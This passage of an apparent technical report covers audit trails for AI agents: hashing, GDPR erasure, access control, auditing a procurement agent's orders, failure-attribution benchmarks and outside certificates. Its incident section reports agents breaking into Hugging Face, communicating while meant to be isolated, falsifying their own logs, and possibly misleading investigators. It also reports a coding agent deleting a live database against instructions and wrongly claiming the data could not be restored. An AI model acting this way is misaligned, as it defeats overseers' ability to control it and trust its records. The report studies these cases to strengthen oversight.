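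The fingerprint uses a key because, without one, people could guess short contents. Amounts up to EUR 100,000, counted in cents, give only ten million possibilities, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds to find the match. Sharif's draft says that nobody can recover data from its fingerprint, and it keeps the fingerprint even after the data is deleted. That is reasonable for a long document but wrong for an employee number, which is short enough to guess.

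In its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, strongly discourages storing personal data on a chain as plain text. It describes encryption, keyed hashes and similar methods as ways to reduce the risk, but warns that security measures are no full guarantee and that whatever replaces a person's identifier may still be personal data. Even after the company deletes $m$ and $k$, someone with the shift roster could identify the manager from the time and order number that remain in the log.

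These guidelines only partly cover chains that one organisation controls, including the procurement company's internal log. The EDPB still expects the company to assess whether it needs such a chain.

The guidelines apply more directly to anchors published on a public blockchain. The risk is small, because a single root over 100 keyed hashes reveals practically nothing about anyone. But the EDPB wants organisations to favour blockchains with restricted participation and to document good reasons for any other choice, and Agent Flight Recorder is designed mainly for blockchains open to everyone. Organisations can avoid having to justify a public blockchain by using a timestamping authority instead.

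### Encrypting fields and destroying keys

Encrypting individual fields lets the company show a purchase without showing who asked for it. The encrypted data is still personal data for anyone who has the key, and encryption becomes easier to break over time. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes a warning from the 2025 draft of those guidelines that even flawless encryption "will be overtaken by time" if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. The final version made very few changes to that draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The risk is lower for a log kept for a fixed period than for a public blockchain.

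Companies can also erase data by destroying the key, which is useful when copies of the encrypted text sit on backup tapes. It works only if the key can't come back. In Agent Flight Recorder, one master secret generates a key for each epoch, and that key generates one for each event:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\textit{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys, always gives the same result from the same inputs. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that deleting $k_{t,i}$, the key for the manager's order, therefore achieves nothing while $K_t$ exists, because the key can be derived again. $K_t$ can likewise be derived again from the master secret, and destroying the master secret makes every record unreadable. A company that expects erasure requests should instead give each record its own random key and keep the keys out of the ordinary backups.

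Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, on what the remaining data reveals and on the retention policy, and they do not claim that their method is legally sufficient. *aiAuthZ* states more confidently that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist. Its software clears the encrypted contents themselves once the retention period ends, which is easier to defend than leaving them in place without a key.

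### Who may read the trail

Derived keys are better suited to controlling who can read which events. An auditor who samples three purchases out of a thousand can receive three keys, which don't help her open the other 997. The weak point is the epoch key, which opens every event in its group. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if a court orders the company to hand over that key, the rest of the group loses its protection.

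Schneier and Kelsey tied permission to read an entry to its type. Each entry's encryption key depends partly on that type, so if a reader allowed to see purchases requests an approval by labeling it a purchase, the key they get won't decrypt it. Readers also can't use an encryption key to forge an entry, because nobody can derive the entry's authentication key from it.

For the procurement agent, a sensible division would be:

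| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Administrator who stores the trail | Encrypted contents and hashes, but no reading keys |
| Head of purchasing | His own approvals and the orders they concern |
| Auditor | The purchases in her sample, and hashes for the rest |
| Investigator after an incident | All records of the affected agent, once a second person agrees |
| The head of purchasing's manager | Summary results of the control, without individual opening times |

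Opening a record should create a governance record with the reader's name and their reason for opening it. Otherwise, someone could browse a colleague's approvals for a year without leaving any trace in the log.

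## Auditing agents and reconstructing events from the records

In December 2026, the auditor who picked the scanner order for her sample reviews everything the procurement agent bought from June to August. She has the audit trail, the purchasing system, and the company's lists of employees and their permissions. First she checks the trail's hashes against the copies that the company sent out at the time. The hashes match, so nobody has altered those records since then, but some orders may never have reached the trail.

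### Matching the trail to the purchasing system

The purchasing system contains 412 orders from the agent's account. The trail contains 409 action records with the outcome "created", so at least three orders lack a complete record.

There could be more, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Let $P$ be the set of order numbers in the purchasing system and $T$ the set in the trail. Then

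$$|P| - |T| = |P \setminus T| - |T \setminus P|$$

where $P \setminus T$ contains the orders without a record and $T \setminus P$ the records without an order. A difference of three could mean three missing records, or ten missing records and seven for orders that don't exist. The auditor therefore matches individual order numbers. All 409 records match an order, which leaves three orders to explain:

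- An employee placed PO-88207 by hand while logged in as the agent.
- The gateway recorded its decision on PO-88344 but crashed before it could add the outcome.
- PO-88530, for EUR 2,400, has no record at all.

The crash is the least worrying, since the purchasing system supplies the missing outcome. The agent didn't issue PO-88207, but the order shows that anyone with the agent's login can bypass the gateway and spend money without a check.

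The auditor should extract the list of orders herself or watch someone do it, since a list prepared by the agent's own team might leave out the same orders as the trail. She should also compare the trail with supplier invoices and bank payments, because purchases made by company card never reach the purchasing system. Refused orders don't reach that system either, so these comparisons can't show that a refusal is missing from the trail. To find missing refusals, she has to rely on gaps in the gateway's numbering.

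### Testing authority, rules, approvals and exceptions

All the records have the same fields, so a program can test every one of the 409 instead of a sample. The results might look like this:

| Test | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The delegation chain with the permissions in force that day | One chain starts with a manager who had left a week earlier |
| Rule version | The recorded version with the release records | All match |
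| Decision | The recorded decision with a rerun of the rule on the recorded facts | All match |
| Approval | The order with the approval's fingerprint, approver and time | 30 orders were above the limit, and 28 have a valid approval |
| Exceptions | The other two orders with the exception they relied on | One came two days after the exception ended |

The program has to check each order against the permissions in force on the day it was placed. With December's list, it would wrongly flag orders by people who have since changed jobs and pass orders by people who gained the permission later.

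The finance director had allowed the warehouse to order up to EUR 8,000 without approval until 21 June, but the engineer who added this exception to the rule set left out the end date. The software therefore let an order through without approval on 23 June. That order passed the rerun because the software had applied the rules as written. Rerunning a rule can show that the software followed it, but the auditor also has to compare the rule with the decision that authorised it.

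### Whether a control was well designed and whether it kept working

Auditors assess a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would achieve its objective when working as specified, and it operated effectively if it worked that way throughout the audit period.

The spending rule has a design fault. It adds up spending only within a single task, so it misses a purchase split across two. The software applies the rule correctly in each task, and even a year of clean records wouldn't reveal the fault. The auditor finds it by comparing the rule with the objective, "spending is authorised", and by trying a split purchase in a test system.

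Suppose instead that the rule was sound but an engineer switched the gateway off for an afternoon in July and let orders through directly. That would be a failure of operation. To rule it out, the auditor needs evidence from the whole period that shows, for example, when the gateway was running, which rule version each copy of the gateway had loaded, and whether the purchasing system accepted agents' orders by any other route.

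Auditors commonly test an automated control once for each type of case and then rely on evidence that the software didn't change. The company replaced version 7 of the rules with version 8 on 1 July, so the auditor needs to test each version separately. The auditor also needs to test more than one of the head of purchasing's decisions under each version, because a person can be less careful on some days than others. If no order had exceeded the limit all summer, the auditor would have no evidence from real orders that the approval step worked.

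The distinction also determines the repair. If the company has no step for copying end dates into the rules, the late exception is a design fault and will recur with every exception. If the step exists and the engineer skipped it, a new rule won't help, and the company has to find out why it was skipped.

### Reconstructing an order whose record is missing

PO-88530 still has no record. Tallam sets a standard for such cases, under which the remaining records should put limits on what could have happened. Let $E$ be the full set of records, $E'$ the part the auditor has, and $A$ the actions that really took place. A reconstruction $\mathrm{Rec}(E')$ is the set of actions that the available records leave possible. It has to meet two conditions:

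$$A \subseteq \mathrm{Rec}(E') \qquad\text{and}\qquad E' \subseteq E'' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Rec}(E'') \subseteq \mathrm{Rec}(E')$$

A reconstruction is a set of possible events. It must include everything that happened, and further records may narrow it but not widen it. Allowing every possible event would meet both requirements but be useless, so the value of a reconstruction depends on how far the evidence narrows the set.

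The gateway numbers its records, and on 20 July number 1186 is missing between one written at 14:03 and another at 14:06. The auditor can narrow down what it contained:

| Evidence added | What the missing record could describe |
|---|---|
| The gap in the numbering | Any request from any agent behind the gateway, allowed or refused |
| The agents' permissions that day | A catalogue search, a quote, a budget check or a purchase order |
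| The next record in the same task, whose running total is EUR 2,400 higher than the recorded orders explain | A purchase order for EUR 2,400 |
| The purchasing system | PO-88530, placed at 14:05 |

At that point the task's total was EUR 4,300 and the limit in force was EUR 10,000, so the auditor can conclude that the order didn't need approval, although she has never seen its record. She can't be certain who requested it, but the other records in the task name the same manager, who probably requested this order too. The auditor also can't rule out that the gateway refused the order and the agent then placed it by another route.

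If the order had been for EUR 12,000, she would have searched the governance records for an approval. If their numbering had no gaps and none contained an approval covering the order, the order would have broken the rule regardless of what record 1186 contained.

All of this depends on the auditor being able to see the gap. Tallam requires an audit trail to distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here", and each record to identify related records so that an auditor knows what to look for. If the records weren't numbered, the gap at 14:05 on 20 July would look like a time when the agent took no action.

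Tallam tested a reconstruction function on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and it never left out a real action. The paper also reports that the reconstruction "never shrinks as more records become available", but under the definition it should shrink or stay the same. This may be a wording error, but as reported, the test doesn't confirm that extra records narrow the possibilities. The definition also assumes that the records are true, so a forged record would narrow the possibilities to the wrong set.

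### How well people and models find the cause of a failure

Knowing what an agent did doesn't explain why. If the agent orders 120 scanners instead of 12, the cause could be the manager's wording, the assistant's summary, a misread quote or the last tool call. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. They mostly test it by giving a transcript of the failed run to a language model, called the judge.

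*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a judge must identify the earliest step whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that took it. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. People also found the task hard. Three experts needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

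In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type of error right only 11% of the time.

Scores have risen since, mostly because researchers changed how the judge examines the records. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) had models assess each operation in *TRAIL*'s long traces separately. This raised the combined score to about 62% on one part of the benchmark and 64% on the other, while newer models reading a whole trace at once did no better than those of 2025. *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of failures from Who&When's automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from its hand-built system. On longer runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) averaged 34.1%, compared with 25.7% when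 the same model just read the transcript.

Finding the cause of a failure also depends on what the company records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces, including everything each agent received as input. With the full trace and the task's correct answer, their standard method named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. The step score fell to 17% without the inputs and the description of the system, and rose only to 33.3% when the method could rerun parts of the task. An investigator who has the agent's order but not the quote it read is similarly missing an input.

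### Whether the answers name real causes

High scores on failure-attribution benchmarks can mislead. In two newer benchmarks, Who&When Pro and AFTraj, researchers created failures by inserting an error into a run. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the inserted errors leave traces in the wording. In Who&When Pro's runs from two agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors. Three general-purpose judges, which didn't rely on the same clues, scored between 56% and 59% on runs from one of these systems. Small models trained on the benchmark's answers scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added harmless text after the error.

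AFTraj contains both inserted errors and natural failures, which agents produced by themselves. A word-based classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors, but it found only 20.0% of the natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. A company choosing a review tool should therefore test it on the company's own past failures, because a tool that catches every inserted error may only have learned what inserted errors look like.

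Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided labels and measured causes directly. They took failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from many points along each run, and counted how often it succeeded. If $h_t$ is everything that had happened up to step $t$, the value of that point and the loss at the step are

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t), \qquad \Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

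Suppose the procurement agent has an 80% chance of a correct order after its catalogue search, 75% after reading the quote, and 20% after misinterpreting "box of 10" as a single scanner. The purchasing system later returns a budget error. The misinterpretation caused the largest drop, 55 percentage points, but a judge reading the transcript might well blame the step with the error message.

Four judges gave 188 answers across 47 failed runs, and seven of those answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. The chance of success didn't fall at about two thirds of the labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did so in one of ten, but the chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten labels tested from this annotator.

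These results understate the judges' accuracy for two reasons. First, the researchers confirmed both ends of the largest drop with the full number of restarts in only 13 of the 47 runs. Second, $\Delta_t$ compares a step with what the same agent usually does at that point. If the agent misreads "box of 10" nearly every time, its chance of success is already low before it opens the quote, so the misreading causes hardly any drop, even though most people would call it the mistake. Still, the judges' answers are not good enough to decide who or what was responsible.

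Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the agent to the moment before the failure, changing only the suspected cause, and letting it continue. For the scanners, that would mean rerunning the task with "10 scanners per box" instead of "box of 10".

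Restoring the exact conditions of an agent's run is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a low rate of simulated tool failures and in 20 at a higher rate. The differences disappeared when the saved state also included the position of a random number generator. An investigator should therefore first rerun the task unchanged and compare it with the original record, because reruns can agree with each other and still differ from the original. Where the model's provider doesn't allow exact repetition, the investigator has to run both the unchanged and changed versions of the task many times and compare how often each one fails.

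### Reviewing millions of records by machine

Nobody can read a million action records, but code can check every one for a missing approval, an expired exception or an order without a match. A company should use code for every check that can be written as a rule before using a model to judge the records.

Experts can feasibly investigate failed runs if something reliable selects the cases. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, a million runs contain 1,000 failures, which would take about 450 hours to investigate at 27 minutes each. Judges are a poor way to select them, because a judge that finds mistakes in eight of ten successful runs would flag around 800,000 of the million. With a sample of only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but even 44% would be far too many to review. Some of the flagged mistakes are probably real ones that the agent later corrected, which is useful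 to an engineer but not to someone looking for failed purchases. Returned goods, disputed invoices and complaints from the warehouse are better signals that a purchase went wrong.

Models can help reviewers decide where to start reading in a long transcript. Reviewers should treat a model's findings as leads until they have checked the underlying records, and they should also read a random sample of the records the model passed. If they find no faults in 300 of these records, about 1% of the passed records could still be faulty, or 10,000 in a million. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would contain no faulty records about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$).

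The reviewing model also needs supervision. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

### What the records established in two incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. OpenAI had far better records than most companies will have, including the agents' raw reasoning.

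The records showed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had earlier said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. After reading the agents' recorded reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

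METR checked completeness much as the auditor did with the purchase orders, by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set covered only slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

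Several other weaknesses limited what the investigators could conclude:

- About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which the agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a skilful falsification might have left no trace.
- Individual actions had no timestamps. METR had to estimate them and checked the method against 20 exact times.
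- OpenAI copied the messages after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR considers it unlikely that they changed anything important but couldn't rule it out.
- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't run it again to test an explanation.

The false entries are the strongest reason to deny the agent access to the recorder. After an incident, a company should also preserve the model version involved, or have the vendor preserve it, even if the company stops using it.

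METR had six days on site and left most of the transcript reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per transcript. These analysis agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose. A company that uses a model to review agents' work should at least choose a different model from the one that ran those agents.

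OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, but METR took no payment and says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. In October 2026, METR also reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps in coverage.

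In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software executives, although its founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing. The public account rests largely on screenshots that Lemkin posted, which show his instruction and the agent's admission that it had ignored it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but the model generated that text when asked for an explanation, and it doesn't establish the cause. The agent said that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Investigators can use an agent's account of an incident to decide what to check, but they need to examine the database itself to determine its state.

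### How many companies could produce such evidence

A widely repeated figure is that 68% of organisations can't tell their AI agents' actions from those of people. It comes from a survey reported in a Cloud Security Alliance press release of 24 March, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals, according to *68% of Organizations Can't Tell What's an AI Agent* (Pico, 2026). Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, commissioned it.

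The claim has become stronger as it has spread. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that respondents couldn't "very clearly" distinguish the two, so the 68% presumably includes people who would have said "fairly clearly". ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* applies the figure to workers instead of organisations. Two less-quoted answers from the same survey are more informative because they describe how agents were set up, not respondents' impressions. 43% of organisations used shared or generic accounts for agents, and at 31% agents sometimes worked under a person's identity. An auditor at any of these companies would struggle to attribute some of the orders, as with PO-88207.

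Tracing an action back to its origin seems to be rarer still. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata Identity, another vendor, only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions across all their environments to the person or system that started them. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by the identity software vendor Okta, found that fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were or what they were authorised to do. A further Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises, and audit trails don't cover agents that a company doesn't know it has.

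At least three of these surveys were paid for by vendors that sell products meant to fix the problem, and all of the surveys asked people what they believed about their own companies. A better survey would pick one agent action from last month and give the company a day to produce records showing who requested it, which rule applied and the approval. The share of companies that could do so might be lower than 28%, since people tend to discover gaps in their records when they need to use them.

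### What certificates and outside reports attest

A supplier or customer who can't examine the records may ask for an outside body's assurance instead. Three kinds are relevant to agents, and they cover different things:

| Assurance | What the outside body examines | What it leaves open for the EUR 5,000 rule |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation's system for managing AI meets the standard | Whether the rule stopped any particular order |
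| SOC 2 report | A service provider's controls, mainly for security | Whether the customer set the limit correctly |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent product's safeguards, including technical tests | How the agent behaves with the buyer's tools and rules |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The auditors sample evidence that people follow the organisation's own policies. The certificate applies only to the scope printed on it, which may be one product or one office. A company could truthfully display its certificate even if the procurement agent is outside that scope.

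A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures. For an agent that handles money, a buyer should ask for a Type 2 report and check whether it includes processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised.

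The provider writes the description of its own system, and the report lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. The procurement agent's vendor might have an excellent report that lists "customers set and review spending limits" as one of those controls. In that case, the accountant would not have tested the EUR 5,000 limit.

AIUC-1 is a newer scheme made specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025 and also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a financial reason to want the tests to find problems. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the safeguards, and testers attack the agent at least every three months, so the results reflect the current product more closely than a yearly review would. But the testers examine the product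 as the vendor presents it, not the system a buyer creates by connecting the agent to its own purchasing system and writing its own rules.

None of the three includes the comparison that revealed PO-88530. A company that wants outside confirmation can hire an accountant to carry out agreed procedures, such as matching every order from June to August to an action record and every order above the limit to an approval. The accountant reports what each procedure found without giving a general opinion. A supplier's bank would learn more about this agent from a report that 409 of 412 orders had complete records, with an explanation of the other three, than from any of the certificates.
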